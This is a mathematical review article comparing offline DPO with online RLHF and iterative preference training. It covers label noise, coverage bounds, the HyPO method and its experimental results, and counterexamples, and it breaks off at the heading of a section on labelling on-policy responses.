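# Preference confidence, label noise and the gap between offline and online preference alignment

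## Preference labels, rewards and what counts as online

Preference alignment is a late stage in training a language model. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same request, ask people which response in each pair they prefer, and adjust the model to give more responses of the preferred kind. The adjustment can run offline, on a fixed set of comparisons, or online, on responses that the model produces during training. Offline training is simpler and cheaper, but online training usually produces a better model even when both start from the same human comparisons, and theorists disagree about why.

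A *prompt*, $x$, is the text the model receives, and a *response*, $y$, is the whole text it returns. The model builds a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, but most of the theory treats the complete response as a single choice. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, consider this a reasonable simplification because adding a token to a text has only one possible result. A language model is then a *policy*, which gives a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses for each prompt. The *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before preference training, usually after developers have fine-tuned it on good example responses. An *offline preference dataset* is a fixed collection of triples $(x, y_w, y_l)$, each containing a prompt, the winning response and the losing response. Its labels are *hard* labels, which name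 a winner without showing whether the choice was close. A *soft* label gives the probability that one response beats the other.

### Rewards behind preferences

Most work on the subject assumes that a hidden score lies behind people's choices. The Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952, assigns each response a reward $r^*(x,y)$ and makes the probability of preferring one response to another depend on the difference:

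$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward difference of $\ln 4$, about 1.39, gives the higher-reward response an 80% chance, and a difference of 4.6 gives it 99%. No finite difference gives certainty, so if rewards are bounded, every comparison has some chance of disagreement. Because only the difference enters the formula, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the preference probabilities.

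Because the model gives each response a single score, it cannot represent cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Song and colleagues accept this restriction to keep their analysis simple. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, call the assumption unreasonable for data pooled across many raters, though they also keep it for most of their argument. Their worry is fair, because majority preferences can form a cycle even when each rater's preferences are consistent.

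Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older way of using such data, has two stages. Developers first fit an *explicit reward model* $r_\phi$, a separate network that gives each response a score, by choosing the parameters under which the recorded labels are most probable. This means minimising

$$-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))\big].$$

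The network often starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. In the second stage they train the policy to earn high scores without moving too far from where it began:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\, y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

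The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for departing. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The expectation in the KL term is over responses from $\pi$, the policy in training, so estimating the penalty directly requires sampling from that policy as it changes.

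### How DPO removes the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues showed that the second stage has an exact analytical solution, which makes the reward model unnecessary. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), is the standard offline algorithm.

Take one prompt and any reward function $r$. Both terms of the objective are averages over $y \sim \pi$, so they combine into one. Dividing by $-\beta$ then turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

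$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right].$$

The reward term can move inside the logarithm, where it multiplies the denominator and makes it $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. That expression is the reference policy with each response weighted up or down by its reward. The weighted values do not generally sum to one, but dividing by their total repairs this. The total is the *partition function*,

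$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right),$$

and the division yields a proper policy,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right).$$

The quantity to minimise is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The partition function $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy.

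For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, the reference policy gives each half the time, and people prefer A with probability 80%, so A's reward is $\ln 4$ higher than B's. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy favours A by 4 to 1. With $\beta = 0.5$ the odds are 16 to 1, and with $\beta = 0.1$ they are about a million to one. A policy that almost never gives B can therefore be optimal even though a fifth of people prefer B, because the probability that the policy gives a response depends on $\beta$ as well as on the probability that people prefer it.

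Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly for a real language model, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues instead read the equation backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry model compares two responses to the *same* prompt and uses only the difference of their rewards, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. Applied to the true reward $r^*$, this leaves

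$$p^*(y_1\succ y_2\mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right).$$

The human preference probability now depends on the optimal policy and the reference policy, with no separate reward in sight. One can put a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$ and fit it to the recorded labels by maximum likelihood, just as one would have fitted a reward model. The score of a response is now the policy's *implicit reward*, a scaled difference of two log-probabilities:

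$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

With this score in place of $r_\phi$, the loss of the reward model becomes the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

The implicit reward is positive for responses that training has made more likely than they were under the reference policy and negative for those it has made less likely. Each training step raises the log-probability of the winning response relative to that of the losing one, with most weight on pairs that the implicit reward puts in the wrong order. The loss depends only on this relative change, so both responses can become less likely, and Song and colleagues note that researchers have seen this happen with DPO. DPO needs no reward model and draws no samples during training,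 but it needs a frozen copy of the reference policy to supply $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

Writing rewards in this form loses no expressive power, at least in principle. Two reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every family of such functions contains one of the implicit form, which can be found by subtracting $\beta\log Z(x)$ from any other member. Because of results like this, early work described DPO and RLHF as equivalent. Song and colleagues object that the equivalence requires the implicit reward to be right for every possible response. Fitting a model to data can at best make the reward right on average over responses like those in the data, so the outcome depends heavily on coverage, which is how well the data's responses span those the trained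 policy might give.

### Disagreement is not error

The derivation treats each label as a draw from $p^*$. A label can go against the majority for two different reasons, both of which are often called "noise".

Suppose 80% of judges prefer response A to response B, and a developer asks 1,000 of them. If the records are correct, about 800 labels favour A and 200 favour B. Those 200 labels accurately report what the judges think, and they are the only evidence that the preference is 80% and not 99%. If the developer deleted them as mistakes, all the remaining labels would favour A, which in the Bradley-Terry model corresponds to an infinite difference in reward.

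Now suppose that the recording also goes wrong. Raters click the wrong button, say, with a *flip rate* of 10%, the flip rate being the probability that a recorded label is the reverse of the judgement it should record. Of the 800 judgements for A, 80 end up on B's side, and of the 200 for B, 20 end up on A's. The recorded share for A becomes

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74.$$

A model that fits these records perfectly will estimate a preference of 74% and a reward difference of about 1.05, but the true values are 80% and 1.39. Nearly a third of the labels for B are wrong (80 of 260), compared with about 3% of those for A (20 of 740). The other 180 labels for B are correct, so distrusting every minority label would do more harm than good here.

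A true preference of 74%, recorded without error, would give the same counts. Telling the two cases apart requires outside knowledge of the flip rate or repeated judgements by the same people. This is harder in practice because a dataset of triples normally holds only one label, A or B, per pair, so the developer has to infer the probability from other, similar comparisons.

*Preference confidence*, the probability that one response beats another, can mean either the true probability or an estimate of it. In the example, the true preference confidence is 80%, but a reward model's or a policy's estimate might be 74% or 97%, depending on the data and the fitting. Methods that replace hard labels with soft ones also differ in which problem they address. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) mention two variants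 of DPO, cDPO and rDPO, that use a constant soft label to allow for wrongly recorded preferences. Their own method takes a different probability for each pair from a fitted preference model.

### Three procedures under one name

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways in which a fixed dataset differs from live training. The dataset is *offline* because no new judgements arrive during training. It is also *off-policy* because its responses came from another model or from an earlier state of the one in training. An *on-policy sample* is a response drawn from the current policy. Even when developers sample the pairs from the reference policy itself, as in the original outline of DPO, the data matches the policy only at the first step.

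Papers use "online" for procedures that collect new responses, new judgements, or both. In the version most common in controlled comparisons, the responses are new but the judgements still derive from the offline dataset. Developers fit a reward or preference model to that dataset and use it as a *learned labeller*. The policy generates responses, the labeller picks winners, and the policy trains on the result. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares online and offline versions that share a loss function (IPO, a relative of DPO with a squared error in place of the logistic term) and differ in the source of the responses. Swamy and colleagues draw 25 responses to each prompt, rank them with the reward model, and run DPO on the top and bottom of the list. The *iterative DPO* that Zhang and colleagues study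 repeats this kind of process in rounds, typically with a different portion of the prompts each time. Classical RLHF is also online in this sense, since its reward model is fit to a fixed dataset and scores on-policy samples.

A second meaning involves *fresh labels*, which are new judgements of on-policy samples, made by the source whose preferences the developer wants to learn. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse an idealised case with an exact oracle. In each round the current policy produces pairs of responses, the oracle labels each pair according to the true preference probability $p^*$, and a DPO update on that batch produces the next policy. In real projects, developers have to pay people for labels. OpenAI did so in its early work on fine-tuning GPT-2 to summarise articles and Reddit posts, collecting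 human comparisons throughout training as the policy changed. It reported that the cheaper alternative, showing people samples from the original GPT-2 only, performed poorly on that task. Kim and colleagues point out that methods which gather data in batches after each update are, strictly speaking, only partially online.

The online AI feedback of Guo and colleagues falls between these two meanings. A separate language model, which did not learn its preferences from the offline labels, judges the new responses. Its labels are fresh if the goal is to match that model's preferences. They are only a substitute for people's preferences and have their own errors, but they can add knowledge from outside the dataset.

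Song and colleagues use on-policy samples without labelling them. Their hybrid method, HyPO, applies the DPO loss to the offline pairs and samples from the current policy to estimate a KL penalty. The penalty requires only the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy assign to each sampled response, so no human or model has to judge the response. The ordinary DPO loss contains the same log-ratios but evaluates them only on responses in the dataset, so it doesn't directly constrain the policy's behaviour on other responses.

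Because of these differences, an advantage over offline training needs a different explanation for each procedure. Fresh labels give the learner evidence about preferences that the offline learner never had, so an advantage is unsurprising. HyPO's samples carry no such evidence, but they let training enforce a constraint that the offline loss enforces only in part. An advantage is hardest to explain when the labels come from a learned labeller.

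### The data-processing puzzle

Careful comparisons have found that online alignment outperforms offline alignment. Tang and colleagues tested summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and open-ended chat. At an equal KL distance from the reference policy, the online policies generally won more often, as judged by a separate preference model, and their best scores were higher on all four tasks. This was despite a search over training settings for the offline runs, while the online runs used one fixed set. Swamy and colleagues started reward models and policies from the same checkpoint, trained them on the same summarisation data, and used DPO with identical settings for the online and offline runs. The online runs still did better.

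Information theory gives a reason to expect otherwise. The data processing inequality concerns chains in which each link depends on what came before only through the previous link. Let $P$ stand for people's true preferences, $D$ for the offline dataset, $\hat r$ for the reward model fitted to it, and $\hat L$ for the labels that $\hat r$ assigns to new responses. The chain is

$$P \to D \to \hat r \to \hat L, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad I(P;\hat L) \le I(P;\hat r) \le I(P;D),$$

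where $I$ denotes mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Sampling from the policy does not break the chain, because the policy's own knowledge of $P$ also came from $D$. A million machine-labelled responses can contain no more information about human preferences than the comparisons that trained the labeller, and may well contain less.

If no response in the dataset includes a joke and the policy produces one during online training, the reward model scores it by extrapolating from comparisons of joke-free responses. Swamy and colleagues call labels produced this way "imputed". A policy trained directly on the same comparisons could extrapolate from them too. In ordinary reinforcement learning, as Tang and colleagues observe, the online learner has access to the true reward, so its advantage over an offline learner needs no special explanation,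 but here it has access only to a reward model trained on the existing comparisons.

The argument covers fewer cases than it may seem to. Zhang and colleagues separate comparisons on the same data from those in which the labeller learned from a large external collection of preferences, where better results are expected. Pre-training can have a similar effect, because a reward model built on a stronger language model than the policy could add knowledge that neither the dataset nor the policy contains. Zhang and colleagues rule this out by starting the reward model and the policy from the same checkpoint, as do Swamy and colleagues.

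For the remaining case, Swamy and colleagues prove that two-stage online training and direct offline training return the same policy under certain conditions, which is a stronger result than a limit on information. It holds in a simplified setting without a reference policy, whatever the size or coverage of the dataset, if the explicit reward models and the policies can express exactly the same set of reward functions and both stages of training find their exact optimum. The best-fitting reward model and the best-fitting policy then represent the same reward function, and the reinforcement learning stage only converts the first into the second. A parallel result holds with a reference policy, provided the policy class contains the best solutions. With unlimited computing power, even the online method could work out the reward model's optimal policy without sampling any responses.

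Neither result contradicts the experiments. The inequality limits what the labels can contain, but it doesn't determine how well a particular network, trained for a limited time on a finite dataset, uses it. The equivalence theorem assumes matched model classes and perfect optimisation, and the conclusion that DPO reaches the same optimum as RLHF also requires an implicit reward that is accurate far from the data. An explanation of the gap on shared data must identify which of these conditions fails in practice and show that the failure is large enough to account for it.

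## The case that offline data covers too few responses

Song and colleagues attribute the gap to responses missing from the offline data. If the trained policy produces such responses, the data cannot be used to check their reward. They argue that online RLHF limits how far the policy can move towards these responses and DPO does not, so DPO needs data with much wider coverage. This explanation is compatible with the data processing inequality, because staying close to the reference policy requires no extra information about what people prefer.

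### Two measures of coverage

The analysis assumes the reference policy generated the compared responses, so coverage depends on the ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. If a policy gives a response 20% of the time and the reference policy gives it 1% of the time, the ratio is 20.

*Global coverage* requires one number, $C_{\text{glo}}$, that caps this ratio for every policy under consideration:

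$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}} \quad \text{for all } \pi,$$

where $x$ ranges over the prompts that can occur. If every policy is a candidate, one of them always gives the reference policy's rarest response, so $C_{\text{glo}}$ is one divided by that response's probability. If the reference policy never gives some response, no finite $C_{\text{glo}}$ exists.

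*Local KL-ball coverage* requires the same kind of cap, but only for policies whose average KL divergence from the reference policy is at most some radius $\varepsilon_{\text{kl}}$. These are a subset of all policies, so its constant $C_{\text{loc}}$ never exceeds $C_{\text{glo}}$. A policy that sometimes gives a response the reference policy never gives has an infinite KL divergence, so no finite radius includes it. $C_{\text{loc}}$ can therefore be finite even when $C_{\text{glo}}$ is not.

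### From reward error to a worse policy

Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true reward of a policy minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the reference policy, and let $\pi^*$ be the policy that maximises it. Song and colleagues assume that the fitted reward $\hat r$ is accurate on average where the data lies:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\hat r(x,y)-r^*(x,y))^2\big]\le\varepsilon.$$

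For RLHF, $\hat r$ is the reward model. For DPO it is the implicit reward, adjusted by an amount that depends only on the prompt. They then prove that

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{DPO}})=O\big(C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big), \qquad J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{RLHF}})=O\big(C_{\text{loc}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big),$$

where $O(\cdot)$ means "at most a fixed multiple of". The radius for $C_{\text{loc}}$ is $2R'/\beta$, where $R'$ is the largest score, positive or negative, that the reward model can give.

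Both proofs take the same route. Fix a prompt, write $e(y)=r^*(y)-\hat r(y)$ for the reward error, and let $\hat\pi$ be the trained policy. This policy is optimal for $\hat r$, so $\pi^*$ can't beat it on $\hat r$. The KL terms cancel in the comparison, which leaves

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\mathbb{E}_{y_1\sim\pi^*,\,y_2\sim\hat\pi}\big[e(y_1)-e(y_2)\big].$$

The trained policy falls short only to the extent that $\hat r$ underrates the best policy's responses or overrates its own. An average is never larger than the corresponding root mean square, so it is enough to bound the average of $(e(y_1)-e(y_2))^2$. The difficulty is that this average runs over responses from $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$, whereas the accuracy assumption concerns responses from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Reweighting moves from one distribution to the other:

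$$\mathbb{E}_{\substack{y_1\sim\pi^*\\ y_2\sim\hat\pi}}\big[(e(y_1)-e(y_2))^2\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}\cdot\frac{\hat\pi(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\,(e(y_1)-e(y_2))^2\right].$$

Each ratio is at most $C$, so the right-hand side is at most $C^2$ times the average squared error on the data, and taking the square root gives the factor $C$. The DPO bound requires $C_{\text{glo}}$ because the DPO policy could lie anywhere, while $C_{\text{loc}}$ is enough for an RLHF policy because it lies within the KL ball.

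Suppose the fitted reward is right except for one response, which it overrates by 1 and which the reference policy gives once in 10,000 times. The root-mean-square error on the data is only 0.01, but a policy that always gives this response has an error of 1. The theorem's bound on the loss is loose here, at about 100, because it multiplies 0.01 by a ratio of 10,000. More data helps, because the guaranteed squared error is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons. But a $C$ ten times as large requires a hundred times as many comparisons for the same guarantee.

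Song and colleagues need an example in which DPO fails, because two upper bounds with different constants don't prove that one method is worse than the other.

### A bad policy with the same DPO loss

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and $\beta=1$. The reference policy generates $y_1$ and $y_2$ half the time each and never generates $y_3$, so $y_3$ never appears in the data. People prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability 60%, and the optimal policy generates $y_1$ 60% of the time and $y_2$ 40% of the time. Now suppose another policy's implicit rewards for $y_1$ and $y_2$ are both 0.1 lower than the optimal policy's.

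| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Optimal policy | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Implicit reward of the optimal policy | 0.182 | −0.223 | – |
| The same, lowered by 0.1 | 0.082 | −0.323 | – |
| Resulting policy | 0.543 | 0.362 | 0.095 |

Lowering an implicit reward by 0.1 multiplies the response's probability by $e^{-0.1}$, or about 0.905. The two covered responses now have 90.5% of the probability, and the other 9.5% has to go to $y_3$. The difference between the two implicit rewards is still 0.405, so the DPO loss does not change. The squared reward error on the data is 0.01. But the KL divergence now includes the term $0.095\ln(0.095/0)$, which is infinite, so $J$ is minus infinity no matter how good $y_3$ is.

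Even lowering both rewards by only 0.001 puts about 0.1% of the probability on $y_3$, and the divergence is still infinite. Lowering both by 3 gives $y_3$ 95% of the probability without changing the DPO loss. Song and colleagues' example strengthens an earlier construction from *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), which relied on preferences that were certain, implying unbounded rewards, and on arbitrarily large errors in the fitted reward. Song and colleagues give a similar example for IPO, whose loss also fixes only the ratio between the probabilities of the covered responses.

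The same change is harmless with an explicit reward model. If the model's scores for $y_1$ and $y_2$ both fall by 0.1, the partition function shrinks by the same factor as their weighted probabilities, so the optimal policy is again (0.6, 0.4, 0). The third response stays at zero because its reference probability is zero and is multiplied by a finite weight.

More generally, substituting the optimal policy into the KL divergence gives

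$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{RLHF}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\frac{1}{\beta}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{RLHF}}}[\hat r(y)]-\log Z\;\le\;\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{RLHF}}}[\hat r(y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\hat r(y)]\Big)\le\frac{2R'}{\beta}.$$

The first inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality). The second holds because two averages of scores between $-R'$ and $R'$ differ by at most $2R'$. The RLHF policy therefore lies in the KL ball.

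The proof depends on the bound on the reward model's scores. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would fail in the same way if the reward model gave $y_3$ an infinite score. They consider an infinite score unrealistic because developers routinely clip or normalise rewards during online training. They see no equally natural limit on DPO's implicit reward.

In the counterexample, RLHF does better because, like the optimal policy, it never gives $y_3$. Exploring would gain nothing there, since the only response left to explore is one the optimal policy avoids. Later accounts have sometimes misread this result. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, links it to exploration and suggests that online methods can reach high-reward regions that the data don't cover.

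### Adding the missing penalty

HyPO follows directly from this diagnosis. If DPO fails because it admits policies with an unlimited KL divergence, one could discard every policy whose divergence exceeds $2R'/\beta$ and minimise the DPO loss over the rest. Song and colleagues prove that this procedure would have a guarantee of the RLHF kind, with $C_{\text{loc}}$ in place of $C_{\text{glo}}$. Nobody can sort through all the policies a network could represent, so they turn the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight $\lambda$:

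$$\min_\pi\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

HyPO estimates the penalty on samples from the current policy. In the counterexample, about one in ten samples from the bad policy would be $y_3$. The log-ratio for that response would be very large, so training would push its probability down.

In 2024 they tested HyPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using two models from Pythia, an open family of language models. GPT-4 judged the summaries for a sample of 600 posts. The table gives means over three training runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

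| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% (2.5) | 44.9 (1.3) |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% (2.4) | 27.1 (2.3) |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% (0.4) | 69.0 (3.1) |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% (1.9) | 49.0 (4.2) |

HyPO reduced the KL divergence by 40% on the smaller model and 29% on the larger one. The evidence that it improved quality is weaker, particularly at 1.4B, where the gain of about four points is less than twice the standard deviation between runs. Both methods used $\beta=0.05$, so the comparison doesn't show how HyPO would perform against DPO with a larger $\beta$. Sampling also slowed training, which took four to five hours with HyPO and one to two with DPO.

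The results for general chat are harder to interpret. Song and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and to 30.7% with HyPO. On MT-Bench, which scores answers out of ten, DPO lowered the average from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. But HyPO also included a penalty on long responses in this experiment, so the KL penalty may not account for all of its advantage over DPO.

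HyPO still won less often than PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, on the summarisation task. Song and colleagues think this may mean their theory doesn't account for everything that makes online RLHF work, and suggest that explicit reward models may generalise better. Tang and colleagues, who tested coverage along with several other hypotheses, concluded that on-policy sampling was indispensable. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the abbreviation HyPO for a different method, Hybrid-DPO, which modifies the DPO loss itself.

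### When every response is possible

The reference policy in the counterexample is unlike any ordinary language model. Language models compute probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates a score for each possible next token and rescales the results to sum to one. This gives every token, and therefore every response, a nonzero probability, so $C_{\text{glo}}$ is finite.

If the reference policy gives $y_3$ with a probability of one in a million, the bad policy's KL divergence is about 1.02, which is higher than the optimal policy's 0.02 but still modest. But responses can be far less likely than that. A text of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one in ten, has a probability of $10^{-100}$. If $y_3$ has that probability, the bad policy's divergence is about 22 and $C_{\text{glo}}$ is at least $10^{100}$. A bound with such a factor is useless to a developer at any feasible dataset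 size.

The local constant has the same weakness because, as Song and colleagues point out, a small KL divergence still permits huge probability ratios. A policy can have a KL divergence below 1 from the reference policy and still give a response 1% of the time when the reference policy's probability of giving it is about $4\times10^{-46}$. With $R'=1$ and $\beta=0.05$, the radius of the ball is 40. If the rarest response has a probability of $10^{-100}$ under the reference policy, and the ball includes every policy within that radius, one of them gives that response about 17% of the time. The local constant is then only about six times smaller than the global one. The contrast between the bounds therefore depends on a further assumption that Song and colleagues state explicitly, that $C_{\text{loc}}$ is reasonably small.

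The bound on rewards protects RLHF more directly. If all scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the optimal policy can't make any response more than $e^{2R'/\beta}$ times as likely as it is under the reference policy. This limit doesn't depend on how rare the rarest response is, but it becomes very loose when the KL penalty is weak. For $R'=1$, the factor is about 55 when $\beta=0.5$ and about $2\times10^{17}$ when $\beta=0.05$. Song and colleagues also conjecture that the KL penalty is too weak for RLHF to succeed when the data covers only the optimal policy.

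The RLHF theorem also assumes that reinforcement learning finds the exact optimum for the reward model. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) constructs a simple case in which policy optimisation fails despite exact gradients and good initial coverage. Both theorems treat the data distribution as fixed, whereas Kim and colleagues study coverage that improves as the policy generates new data.

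### Whether training finds the bad policy

The counterexample proves that a bad policy can have the same DPO loss as the best one, but not that training would arrive at the bad policy. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) make this objection in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, where they say it is unclear whether DPO could ever return such a policy.

In the simplest setting, gradient descent finds a policy close to the optimal one even when the preference data leave out some responses. Suppose the model has a separate adjustable score for each complete response and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the winner's score and the loser's, so each training step raises one and lowers the other by the same amount, and the scores of unseen responses don't change. If the reference policy is (0.495, 0.495,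 0.01) and training continues until the first two responses reach the correct ratio of 60 to 40, the probability of the unseen third response falls from 1% to 0.98%.

*Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) derives a more general formula under the simplifying assumption that changing one response's score hardly affects the others. In this formula, the change in a response's probability is proportional to its current probability, so a response that starts at zero probability stays at zero.

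Unseen responses can still gain probability if they start with some. Suppose the reference policy gives the winner 10% of the time, the loser 80% and an unseen response 10%. Raising the winner's score by 0.5 and lowering the loser's by 0.5 changes these probabilities to 22%, 65% and 13%. The loser's probability falls by 15 points, and three of those points go to a response that nobody has judged. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proves a related result, that a DPO step can move probability to responses outside the pair, particularly those that were already likely.

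Experiments have found that DPO can shift probability to responses outside the preference data. In a small test with eight prompts and eight responses, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* reports that DPO raised the probability of one such response from 0.11 to 0.23. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) trained the 410-million-parameter Pythia on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and found that the winning and losing responses could both become less likely while probability concentrated on outputs the model was already confident about. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) found that the combined probability of the two responses in each pair fell steadily during DPO training.

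A fall in the probability of the two exact responses in a preference pair is weak evidence that the model now favours responses unlike those in the dataset. The probability may have gone to close paraphrases, which are also absent from the dataset. *Rethinking DPO* argues that similar responses probably lose probability too, but this is an inference from how language models generalise. On the whole, these findings support a milder version of the coverage argument: the DPO loss does not determine what happens to the probabilities of unseen responses, and training tends to favour those the model already found likely rather than those the reference policy would never give.

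### When unseen responses should gain

Sometimes an unseen response ought to become more likely, because a better policy has to take probability from both responses in a pair if neither is very good. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that DPO has no explicit gradient signal to raise the probability of a good response that is missing from the comparisons. DPO can make such a response more likely only through what the model learns about other responses.

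Song and colleagues show how this can happen when responses share features. Their example has three responses with two features each, where $y_1$ is $(1,0)$, $y_2$ is $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $y_3$ is $(0,1)$. The true reward is the first feature plus ten times the second, which gives rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10. The published proof reverses these weights, which would make $y_1$ the best response, but the argument works with the weights as given here. The data compares only $y_1$ and $y_2$. From these comparisons, a linear model can learn that moving half a unit from the first feature to the second adds 4.5 to the reward. Since $y_3$ is another half unit in the same direction, the model gives it 4.5 more than $y_2$.

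With $\beta=1$ and a reference policy that gives each of the three responses a third of the time, DPO ends with probabilities of about 0.0001 for $y_1$, 0.011 for $y_2$ and 0.989 for $y_3$. The probability of $y_2$, the winning response in the data, falls from 33% to 1%, and this improves the policy. The trick in the earlier counterexample doesn't work here, because the comparison of $y_1$ with $y_2$ also determines the probability of $y_3$. In this setting, data has good coverage if it varies along every relevant feature, even if it omits many responses.

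They confirmed the effect in a simulation with 100 responses, each described by 16 features. The data consisted of 10,000 comparisons among 50 of the responses, which did not include the best one. DPO and online training with a reward model both made the best response more likely, while the average log-probability of the preferred responses fell. Online training therefore has no special advantage in extrapolating to responses missing from the data.

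Song and colleagues then removed the shared features, so that learning about one response gave no information about any other. With 500 responses, half of them in the data, DPO raised the average probability of the unseen half even though their rewards were random. If each response had its own softmax score and training used plain gradient descent, this rise could not happen from a uniform starting policy. The scores of the seen responses would spread out around an unchanged average, which would increase the sum of their exponentials and leave less probability for the unseen responses. The rise must therefore come from something else in the set-up, such as the optimiser or the way the policy represents probabilities.

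Shared features can also lead DPO to a worse policy. Gopalan and colleagues construct a case with three responses, $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The reference policy gives each response a third of the time, so $C_{\text{glo}}$ is only 3. The trained policy has a single parameter, and making $y_1$ more likely makes $y_2$, the best response, less likely. If nearly all the comparisons are between $y_1$ and $y_3$, DPO with $\beta=1$ fits them by moving to probabilities of about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, and the average reward falls from 2 to about 1.85. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that global coverage is not sufficient for DPO to find the best policy. The theorem of Song and colleagues still holds, because it assumes a small reward error, and in this example the implicit reward puts $y_2$ one point below $y_3$ when its true reward is two points above.

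## The case for labelling the model's own new responses

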